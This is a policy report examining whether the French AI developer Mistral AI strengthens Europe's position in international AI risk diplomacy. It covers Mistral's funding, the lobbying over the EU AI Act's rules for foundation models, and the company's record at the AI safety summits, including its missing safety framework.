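# Mistral AI and Europe's standing in AI risk diplomacy

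## Mistral and the two claims made for it

Mistral AI is a French company that trains large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three French researchers founded it in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, had spent three years at the Paris office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, the owner of Facebook. By May 2026 the company had about 1,000 staff, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering publication. No other company in the EU has got as far in developing large general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products.

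Supporters argue that a company like Mistral helps Europe in talks between governments on the dangers of advanced AI, because it gives European officials a better understanding of the technology and other governments more reason to listen to them. Critics answer that Mistral has used its access to those officials to weaken the EU's own rules, and that its models trail the leading American and Chinese models.

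### Money and owners

Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists equity rounds of €105 million in June 2023, €385 million in December 2023, €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double the €11.7 billion of a year earlier. Samsung Electronics led the round with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes as the European Commission's own. The five rounds total about €5.8 billion, which is large for Europe but small for the industry. Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, compare the new valuation with $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, the American developers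 of Claude and ChatGPT.

Clubic's *Mistral AI, championne française de l'IA* lists Mistral's shareholders before the September 2026 round, without giving a source. The founders held about 35.5%, French seed investors (including the state investment bank Bpifrance) a little over 27%, the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML 11%, and the American venture fund Andreessen Horowitz about 7%. ASML's finance director sits on Mistral's strategic committee but has no veto. If the €3 billion raised in the round bought only new shares, its investors received about 14% of the company, and each earlier holder's stake shrank by about a seventh unless that holder bought more.

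Ownership matters in diplomacy because a government can promise only what it can get the company to do. No government controls Mistral, but France can block a foreign takeover in a strategic sector, and the EU can regulate the company through its 2024 AI Act. The EU's position is a little awkward, since the Commission's AI Office supervises Mistral under the Act while an EU-backed fund owns part of it.

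### Compute, weights and distance from the frontier

Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using a very large body of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if training the model takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

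Large 4, the model Mistral presented in October 2026, gives a sense of that number. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA*, Mistral says it trained the model on about 4,000 Nvidia chips in its European data centres. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second (a reasonable assumption for this generation of hardware), the cluster performs 4 × 10^18 and passes 10^25 after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A company of Mistral's size can therefore cross the legal threshold in a month and still be well behind rivals with many times as many chips.

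A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Mistral is a near-frontier developer because it trains large models from scratch, but its best one scores below the leaders'. The term "near-frontier" covers both developers a few months behind, who face most of the same dangers as the leaders, and developers two years behind, who are studying problems the leaders have already moved on from.

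Mistral publishes many of its models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. Some have been proprietary, including Mistral Large, released in February 2024 alongside a partnership with Microsoft. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer or its government later decides, if the user has the licence, hardware and skill to run it. FrenchWeb notes that a model as big as Large 4 needs a data centre. Open weights also limit what Mistral can do for a negotiator. Nobody can recall a file once it is public, so a promise of restraint has value only before release. Any government can study a published model without asking Mistral or France.

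In this report, AI risk diplomacy means talks between governments, often with companies present, on limiting severe harms from advanced AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or systems that escape their operators' control. It includes summits, where governments sign declarations and companies make pledges, and technical work among the government institutes that test models. The hardest part is deciding who may use a dangerous model, what a developer must test before release, and what governments tell one another when something goes wrong.

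### Where the claims come from

Mistral itself makes much of the case that it is an asset to Europe abroad. Its white paper, which has a foreword by Mensch, lists "a diminished voice on the global stage" among the costs of relying on foreign technology. In May 2026 Mensch told a committee of the French National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state" of the United States. Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, describes the hearing room as largely empty. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's account of the same hearing, Mensch wanted Europe to keep its say among nations and thought it could gain leverage over its foreign suppliers by exporting its own technology.

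A month later, on 12 June, Mensch got an example when the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone and then restored them in stages. "Nobody asked our opinion," Mensch wrote about the episode in a Le Monde column, quoted in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*.

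These arguments are about supply, meaning who may use a model, at what price, and who can switch it off. A country can buy all its AI from a domestic company and still have nothing to contribute to talks on the severe risks of dangerous models. Each claim therefore needs an explanation of how the company would help Europe gain a place in those talks.

### Insider understanding

People who have trained large models know things that published papers tend to leave out, such as which safety tests a model can pass without being safe, what goes wrong halfway through training, and how much a given safeguard reduces performance. Officials can get this knowledge in several ways.

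The simplest route is advice. A few months after Mensch's first big public appearance in June 2023, the French prime minister's office set up an expert committee on AI strategy. Mitk.am's *Ինչպես է Էմանուել Մակրոնը Ֆրանսիայի սիրելի արհեստական ինտելեկտին բերել համաշխարհային ասպարեզ* (2026), an Armenian-language investigation of Mistral's ties to President Macron, lists Mensch as a member, along with Cédric O, a former digital minister who had joined the Mistral venture. It also lists Gaël Varoquaux, a leading researcher at France's national institute for digital research, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Both could have told the prime minister how developers train models. Mensch's place on the committee therefore shows that Mistral could advise the government, but not whether it offered anything the government could not have learned from members outside Mistral.

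A company's advice also reflects its interests. Mensch told the National Assembly that Anthropic had mastered the marketing of fear with Mythos. He then said that current models really can orchestrate attacks and find vulnerabilities, and that this ability had been rising at every developer at once for about six months. A deputy without technical staff could learn from this that the danger is not limited to one firm. But Mensch's company competes with Anthropic and supplies the armed forces ministry, and in the same session he objected to letting Mythos scan the French army's databases. During the 2023 negotiations on the AI Act, Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, had accused Mistral of defending its business and not the common good.

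Early access is different because it lets a government body test a model weeks before release, while the developer can still change it, and bring the findings to other governments. With open-weight models, this advantage lasts only until release, because everyone can then get the same file.

Officials could learn more from the training process. Logs, data choices, abandoned runs and internal incident reports do not come with the published weights, and a foreign developer has little reason to show them to a European government. If officials can learn anything from Mistral that they cannot learn elsewhere, it is most likely to come from this material. Using Mistral's products is no substitute. Clubic reports that 10,000 civil servants in eight ministries have been trying out an assistant built with Mistral since October 2025. They will learn what the assistant is good for, but very little about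 how its model came to behave as it does.

### Bargaining weight

A party has bargaining weight when it can change what others agree to by offering or withholding something they want. Mistral might give Europe such weight by providing an alternative to foreign suppliers. In the standard model of bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, two parties split equally whatever an agreement adds to their fallbacks, meaning what each would have without one. If the agreement is worth V in total, and the fallbacks of Europe and its counterpart are d_E and d_C, Europe gets (V + d_E − d_C)/2. With V at 10 and both fallbacks at 2, Europe gets 5. If a domestic developer raises Europe's fallback to 4, Europe gets 6 without having to walk out of the talks.

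But a fallback helps Europe only if the counterpart believes in it, and a near-frontier model is a better fallback for office work than for tasks that need the strongest model, such as finding flaws in critical software before an attacker does. Europe also already has another fallback in the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, so Mistral adds only the margin by which it improves on those. DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează* reports that the German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, which its chief executive says halved its costs and worked better overall. A defence ministry may well judge a Chinese model differently than a search engine would, and the margin could be much larger for it.

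Having something to trade, such as a model, computing capacity or a technique that another government wants, is a separate matter. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could withhold such a thing, when its order caused users all over the world to lose access. For Mistral to give Europe comparable leverage, foreign users would have to miss its models badly if they lost them, and a European government would have to be able to control the supply.

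The last possibility is restraint. If governments negotiate limits on training or release, they need every developer that could break the limits to accept them, so whoever can bring in a developer has bargaining power. That power depends on how capable the developer's models are, since a company whose models worry nobody has no restraint to offer. It also depends on the model weights still being private.

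### Commercial value is not diplomatic value

Much of the evidence that Mistral matters is commercial. In September 2026 its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that it had more than 125 customers and was on course for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. Analysts even describe its partnership with Microsoft in diplomatic terms. Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute told Raconteur that the partnership gives Microsoft a "sovereignty buffer", and Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group told Observer that it strengthens Microsoft's negotiating leverage. Microsoft gains that leverage against OpenAI and Anthropic. In Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet*, Mensch says Mistral must keep training models because customers want a guarantee of better ones next year.

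Commercial success could still add to Mistral's diplomatic value, since revenue pays for the training that insider understanding depends on. But political influence can also help the company commercially. According to Mitk.am, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Macron that Mistral needed the backing of France's largest companies, and Macron offered to telephone them. That account doesn't show a diplomatic benefit, which would require Mistral to add to Macron's influence.

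### What would count as evidence

| Route | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who advise officials | An official changes a judgement about a risk because of something that only a developer could have told them | The advice matches the company's commercial interest, or universities had already given it |
| Early access | A European body tests a Mistral model before release and other governments act on the result | Officials get the model on the same day as the public |
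| Study of training and failures | A regulator uses Mistral's internal records to write a rule or a negotiating position | Mistral shows only what the law requires of every developer |
| An alternative supplier | A foreign government or company improves its terms after Europe points to Mistral | In a crisis, Europe can only ask for its access back |
| Something to trade | Another government gives information, access or a seat in exchange for something Mistral makes | Only companies deal with Mistral, and they pay in money |
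| Restraint | Another party offers something for limits on Mistral's training or releases | Governments negotiate limits and nobody asks about Mistral |

An invitation to Mensch gives the company a voice, but it helps Europe only if European officials get something from it, such as a change in the text or a briefing they would otherwise have missed. A seat for France or the EU also proves little by itself, because other governments had reasons to invite Europeans before Mistral existed. The EU has a very large market and is home to ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which Europe obtained something that neither its market nor ASML explains, or in which a country without any such developer obtained the same thing.

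Governments also keep most of their negotiating records secret, so the lack of a documented concession is weak evidence against bargaining weight. A refusal on the record, made when Europe was openly asking for something and had Mistral to point to, is much stronger evidence.

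## 2023: the campaign against rules for foundation models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as those in schools, hiring and policing. Most other uses would face few rules or none. The model behind a chatbot fits badly into this scheme because it has no single purpose. The same model can draft a school essay, rank job applicants or look for flaws in software, and its developer can't know in advance what each customer will do with it.

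The law needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the drafts that followed. In June 2022, while France held the Council's rotating presidency, a Council draft applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI before it reached the market. By December 2022, about a week after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Council had softened this and left the Commission to settle the details later.

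### What Parliament proposed

In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested classing any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) registered 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most of any month that year, according to *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Parliament then dropped the idea. The position it adopted on 14 June created a separate category for foundation models, the usual term in 2023 for general-purpose AI models.

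Article 28b of that text would have required a developer to show the authorities, through testing, design and analysis, that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Independent experts would have taken part in the assessment. The developer would also have had to use datasets that met governance standards and write extensive documentation for companies building on its model. If the model generated text or images, the developer would have had to make clear that a machine had produced them and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. These duties would have applied to foundation models of every size, including open-source ones.

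In the autumn the negotiators moved towards a tiered approach. Under the version that became public on 17 October, all developers of foundation models would have had to respect EU copyright law and let rightsholders opt out of training. A top tier of "very capable foundation models" would also have faced regular vetting by independent auditors and a duty to reduce risks. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) describes plans for red-teaming before release, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards, and for outside audits of the model and its data afterwards. The Future Society, a research organisation, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

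The top tier was the most valuable part of the proposal for Europe's role in AI risk diplomacy. Audits of the strongest American models would have given European officials knowledge of frontier AI that did not depend on having a European developer.

### Cédric O goes to Brussels

Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. While in office, he told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. When he left, France's conflict-of-interest authority barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). He then became a co-founding adviser to Mistral and its main lobbyist. Corporate Europe Observatory also cites reports that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million.

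Mistral opened a Brussels office in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations, according to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article in Social Europe by Bram Vranken, a campaigner at the same watchdog. O had already helped launch an open letter at the end of June with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture capitalist. The 150 European companies that signed it warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability, and of a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and America.

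In July Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, the Commission's digital department. The Commission's briefing for the meeting, which Wang cites, put the American share of foundation models at 73% and the Chinese share at 15%, and treated Europe's dependence on foreign models as a risk. So Mistral did not have to persuade the Commission that Europe needed its own developers. The company met MEPs three times in October, and at the end of the month O told Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, that the Act "could kill our company".

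Three meetings is very few compared with the 277 on AI that MEPs registered between January and mid-October 2023. Two-thirds of those were with companies and trade associations, and OpenAI alone had seven. Mistral's main advantage was its access in Paris, where President Macron invited the company to dinner at the Élysée Palace in June, along with Dust, another French AI start-up. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and watched the head of state announce a decision based on it the next.

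### Regulate the use or the model?

Mensch set out Mistral's position in November. He wanted the law to regulate applications of AI but not the makers of models. He also objected to disclosing training data, and he complained that the draft would favour established companies, none of which were European.

His case for regulating uses has some merit. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows whom it affects and how a mistake would harm them, so it can test for those mistakes, while the developer of the underlying model would have to guess. The AI Act already covered hiring software as a high-risk use, so a second set of duties on the model could be expensive and add little protection. It could also burden harmless products built on the same model, such as live captions for deaf people.

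Bareis answers that a flaw in a foundation model passes into every product built on it. Regulating only the products moves the cost and legal liability from a few large developers to thousands of small companies and public agencies, which are much less likely to find the flaw. The companies that signed O's letter included users of AI as well as developers, so some of them were asking for an arrangement that could have shifted the cost and liability onto them.

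Mensch's argument is even harder to defend for the severe risks that governments discuss at summits. A criminal who uses a model to write malware will not comply with rules for operators of high-risk systems, so rules on use can be enforced against him only after the attack. The developer can test the model and add safeguards before release. Once the developer publishes the weights, no one can hold the model back. Mensch's own position left some room for rules on models. In a podcast interview in early November, he asked regulators to concentrate on the most powerful models, which is fairly close to what the EU adopted a month later.

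### The three governments

France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, adopted Mistral's view or one very close to it. Their ministers met industry representatives in October to discuss cooperation on AI. After the meeting, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". On 9 November, officials from the three countries told a Council working party that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out of the talks that followed.

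The three governments then put their position in a joint paper. Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* quotes their central claim, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, companies could choose whether to sign, and the code would bind those that did. There would be no sanctions at first. Developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines.

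According to Agence Europe, the governments of France, Germany and Italy, all G7 members, tied this code to principles that the G7 had agreed in the Hiroshima AI Process, a diplomatic effort to set common expectations for AI developers. They were proposing to use a voluntary international text in place of binding EU law, when the EU could have offered that law as its own contribution to the international talks. On 30 October, President Biden had issued an executive order that required developers of powerful models to report their red-team safety tests to the American government. If the three governments had succeeded, the American government would have had a stronger claim to that information than the EU.

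A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that an Act without foundation models would be "a historic failure".

### The December deal, duty by duty

The Commission had tried to save the tiers on 20 November with a compromise that defined the top tier by a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The compromise also adopted the three governments' idea of data sheets. The negotiators were short of time, because Spain's presidency of the Council ended in December and Parliament would dissolve for elections the following June. They reached a deal on 9 December, after about 36 hours of talks over three days, and lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

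| Subject | Parliament's text, June 2023 | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every developer assesses and reduces risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Only developers of models with systemic risk do this. They must also run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking |
| Outside experts | Independent experts take part in the assessment | Developers have no general duty to bring in outsiders, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts |
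| Training data | Developers use only data that meets governance standards | Developers describe their data in the documentation |
| Documentation | Extensive documents for every model | Documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, with an exemption for open-source models below the top tier |
| Copyright | A public summary of copyrighted training material | A public summary of training content and a policy for respecting copyright |
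| Environment | Developers reduce and record energy use | Developers state energy consumption in the documentation |
| Open source | No exemption for foundation models | Exemption from the documentation duties only |

The 10^25 threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also place a model that falls below this threshold in the top tier if the model's capabilities justify it.

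A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7.3 billion parameters. Mistral did not publish the amount of text, but a generous guess of 8 trillion tokens gives 6 × 7.3 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^12, or about 3.5 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is nearly thirty times higher. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, was the only model above it. But a fixed threshold covers more models as developers buy more chips, and Mistral's 2026 cluster could do enough computation to pass this one in about a month.

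The open-source exemption frees developers from the documentation duties, but they must still publish the summary of training content and have a copyright policy. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so an open-weight model strong enough to matter in risk diplomacy has to meet the same duties as a closed one.

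Wang and Corporate Europe Observatory treat the deal as a defeat for regulation. The watchdog wrote that little more than transparency rules survived below the threshold, which is a fair description. Above the threshold, the Act still requires developers to test their models for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the duties that bear most directly on severe risks.

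### What Mistral changed

Mistral and the three governments did not get their main demand. The Act contains binding rules for models, enforced with fines. In the last weeks of the talks, the threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25, to the companies' disadvantage. The Act also kept the requirement for a summary of training data, although Mensch, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all objected to such disclosure.

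Where the text did move towards Mistral, others had pushed the same way, often earlier:

- Microsoft asked for a compute threshold to separate ordinary foundation models from advanced ones in a paper dated 13 October, four days before the tiers became public. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the date as a sign that the company had inside knowledge of the talks.
- Google asked the Commission to spare open-source and research models in June 2022, ten months before Mistral existed. The head of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, made a similar request in February 2023.
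- Microsoft wanted the references to independent experts removed. In August 2023 the American government suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

Mistral's influence on the French position is the easiest to believe. France presided over a strict draft in June 2022 and led the opposition to binding rules in November 2023, and Mistral was founded in between. But the market that ChatGPT created also emerged in that period, and a presidency's draft is a compromise among governments, so the 2022 draft may never have been what France wanted. Polu's remark is the most direct testimony that start-ups influenced the French state, but he ran a different company and wrote it five months before the joint paper.

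Mistral's influence cannot explain why Germany and Italy also resisted the rules. Germany had its own company to protect, Aleph Alpha, which held 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, including one with Chancellor Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat in August. Italy had no comparable developer but took the same position. Most likely, Mistral hardened the French government's resistance, and the resistance of three large countries made Parliament fear losing the whole Act. That fear probably explains some of the fall from about ten providers in the top tier to a single model, though nobody has shown how much.

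### Access or expertise?

Wang set out to explain why Mistral, which had 22 employees, and Aleph Alpha seemed to succeed where much larger American companies had failed. The thesis uses process tracing, which reconstructs the events of a single case to check whether each link in a proposed causal chain occurred. It also uses congruence analysis, which compares the predictions of rival explanations with the record. The sources include four versions of the law from June 2022 to December 2023, company position papers, records of lobbying meetings and press reports.

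Wang tests three explanations. The first is that the start-ups had privileged access to their own governments. Wang finds good support for this in the Élysée dinner and Aleph Alpha's meetings. The second is that the start-ups used different arguments or tactics. Wang rejects this because both American and European companies combined private meetings with public pressure and warned that strict rules would damage Europe's competitiveness. Both sides also made threats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe, but took it back two days later.

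The third explanation, that officials found the start-ups' technical information more credible, bears directly on the claim that a national AI company gives officials insider understanding. Wang found no sign that Mistral or Aleph Alpha supplied much technical information that others had not. Google and OpenAI had sent more detailed material, and sent it earlier, while the start-ups mostly talked about the future of European industry. Wang concludes that officials probably did trust the start-ups more, but because they were European and competed with large American companies. Wang calls this evidence indirect because nobody outside the negotiations could observe what officials believed.

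If Wang is right, Mistral steered officials in 2023 more than it informed them. The joint paper fits this reading. Its most technical proposal was the data sheet, which ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* describes as a model card. Researchers at Google had published that idea years before, so a government could have found it without a national AI company.

The study has serious weaknesses. Wang says that American companies had no comparable route to national governments and found little record of their using one. But Corporate Europe Observatory used freedom of information requests to the Swedish government to obtain position papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states during the final negotiations. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of clauses, and Altman toured European capitals. The French government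 may have been more receptive to Mistral, but American companies lobbied national governments too.

The study's comparison of drafts also exaggerates the retreat. Parliament's text of June 2023 was an opening position, and the December deal was a compromise with governments that had never accepted it, so some softening would have come even without lobbying by start-ups. Microsoft and Mistral both wanted fewer models in the top tier, so the outcome cannot show which was more persuasive. Wang relies on campaigning groups for much of the evidence about Mistral, and misattributes O's line about killing the company to Mensch. Wang acknowledges that EU secrecy left gaps in the causal chain and suggests interviewing officials to fill them.

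Its finding about expertise is more reliable than its finding about access, because it does not depend on who won. But it relies on documents that became public, and Mensch may have taught ministers a good deal in private conversations that no lobbying register would show.

### Mistral's defence

Mistral's supporters had a reasonable point about cost. Paperwork for a model takes roughly the same effort whoever built it, so it burdens the smallest developers most. Two full-time compliance officers would have been 9% of Mistral's staff of 22, but a negligible share of Google's. O wrote that Parliament's provisions would in practice prohibit European large language models. A Stanford University study supported this worry somewhat, finding that existing developers mostly fell short of Parliament's requirements. However, they did worst on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use, and the large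 companies also fell short.

The cost argument justifies exempting small developers, but not every developer, as the three governments proposed. Their plan would have relieved OpenAI and Google of the same duties as Mistral. A threshold deals with the problem much better, and the negotiators had a proposal for one by November. After the deal, Mensch told Le Monde that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", although in 2025 Mistral asked for a pause in its application. Andrulis called the final version "fine" and credited a lot of work "on the finish line".

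Mistral argued that the safest way to develop AI was for a community to build and check strong models in public. Outsiders can test an open model in ways they cannot test a closed one. GitHub's chief executive also pointed out that open-source developers are often volunteers with no budget for lawyers. Critics, however, warned of "open-washing", where a company publishes parts of a model to earn the open-source label and escape regulation. Published weights also leave out the training records, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

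Mistral's last argument was that heavy rules would hurt competition by protecting the incumbents it was trying to challenge. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought European companies would more likely end up building applications on American models. Critics also pointed to Mistral's American ties. One of its major investors was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and a long-standing opponent of EU regulation of AI. These ties made Mistral a less convincing symbol of European independence, though they do not make its competition argument wrong.

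### The Senate and the Microsoft deal

On 20 December, Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, raised the accusations in the French Senate. She told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position to weaken the Act, and she attacked O's "spectacular enrichment", according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023). Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that the transparency authority was responsible for preventing conflicts of interest among former ministers. He said the government had listened to everyone and followed only the general interest. Neither offered evidence of how the government had reached its position.

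On 26 February 2024 Mistral and Microsoft announced their partnership. Microsoft invested €15 million and agreed to let Mistral train and distribute models on its servers. The sum was small, about 3% of the €490 million Mistral had raised in 2023, but the deal embarrassed people who had defended the company as Europe's alternative to American technology. Mistral also released Mistral Large as a proprietary model the same day, which weakened the argument from openness.

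MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying to soften the Act. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who closely covered the negotiations over the Act, wrote that many participants had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green MEPs asked the commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of lobbying transparency rules. The Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

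The overlap gave Mistral a commercial interest that the officials it lobbied should have known about. It is much weaker evidence that Microsoft directed the campaign, because the two companies wanted different things in autumn 2023. Microsoft had accepted documentation duties and stricter rules for the most advanced models, and argued about which models the stricter rules should cover. Mistral wanted the law not to regulate model developers. Among the American companies, Google came closest to Mistral's position, having urged the negotiators to reject the stricter tier altogether.

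## November 2023 to February 2026: Mistral at the AI summits

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a week before France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Mistral attended all four.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees, includes Mistral among 40 companies and industry bodies, along with Aleph Alpha and the German defence company Helsing, so attending was no great distinction. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, lists ten countries, the EU and nine companies, if Google and Google DeepMind are counted as one. Mistral was the only company from the EU in this group.

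Italy and Germany both took part in that session without a developer from their own country, as Germany's Aleph Alpha was not included. A European government therefore did not need a company there in order to attend. If anything, a government's standing may have helped its company get in. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported complaints from medium-sized technology companies that only those with the largest models had received invitations. Mistral's one public model was tiny by the standards of OpenAI or Google, so its place in the session probably owed something to France's standing or to what people expected the company to build.

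The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing models before and after release, which is weaker than a promise to submit a model. Axios noted that nobody knew which models governments would test, or when. The summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but only governments signed it, and Mistral left the summit with no firm obligation.

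The governments in the testing session planned to share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries in which a model would be deployed. On paper, this gave France, Germany and Italy a useful claim to results on American models, because people in those countries would use them. That claim did not depend on Mistral. Governments also recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models developed on their own territory, which in France could have included Mistral's.

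France also got the next in-person summit. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gave three reasons to expect a larger French role in governing AI. Two were about Mistral, which he considered a "potentially world-leading AI company" and the national champion in technology that Europe had at last found. The third was that the French state was funding domestic AI. Frank wrote after France had secured the summit and did not argue that Mistral was the reason France got it. His article is good evidence that Mistral raised expectations of France in Washington.

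### What companies promised in Seoul

The UK and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Mistral is again on the participants list, published in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Aleph Alpha is not on the list, though Germany attended. The same ten countries and the EU that issued the Bletchley testing statement also issued the leaders' text, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

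This time the companies had something to sign. The UK government's press release lists Mistral among the 16 that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official page, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks, by the summit in France. Eight clauses set out what the company had to do and explain:

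- **Clause I** requires the developer to assess risks before it deploys a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse and how well the safeguards work.
- **Clause II** requires thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that the developer would find intolerable unless it could reduce them. It must explain how it chose them, give specific examples and monitor how close its models are.
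- **Clause III** requires an explanation of how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds. These include changes to the model's behaviour and security for unreleased weights.
- **Clause IV** covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The developer may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. If no safeguard can achieve this, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
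- **Clauses V and VI** require continued investment in this work, with named responsibilities and enough resources.
- **Clauses VII and VIII** require the developer to report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments and to explain what part outsiders play. It may withhold some sensitive material from the public but should still share it with trusted actors, including its home government.

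A hypothetical developer might decide not to release any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It would have to choose tests for that ability, run them before release, add safeguards if the model scored too high, and test again. If the safeguards failed, it would have to withhold the model.

The weak point is that each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them. The commitments are voluntary and apply only to frontier models, and no one can fine a company for ignoring them.

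The most valuable term for France was "home government", which the text defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. As Mistral's home government, France could help set the company's thresholds and could expect safety information that Mistral kept from the public. The commitments therefore gave France, rather than the EU, access to the knowledge that a national developer is supposed to provide, but only if Mistral did the safety work it had committed to.

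### The missing framework

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most signatories had fallen short, including Mistral, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. It judged them on every component of the promise, so it grouped companies that had published something inadequate with those that had published nothing.

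METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a simpler record. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had no framework from Mistral. METR's list of December 2025 still had none. By then the 16 original signatories stood as follows:

| Record by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
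| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance) and Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

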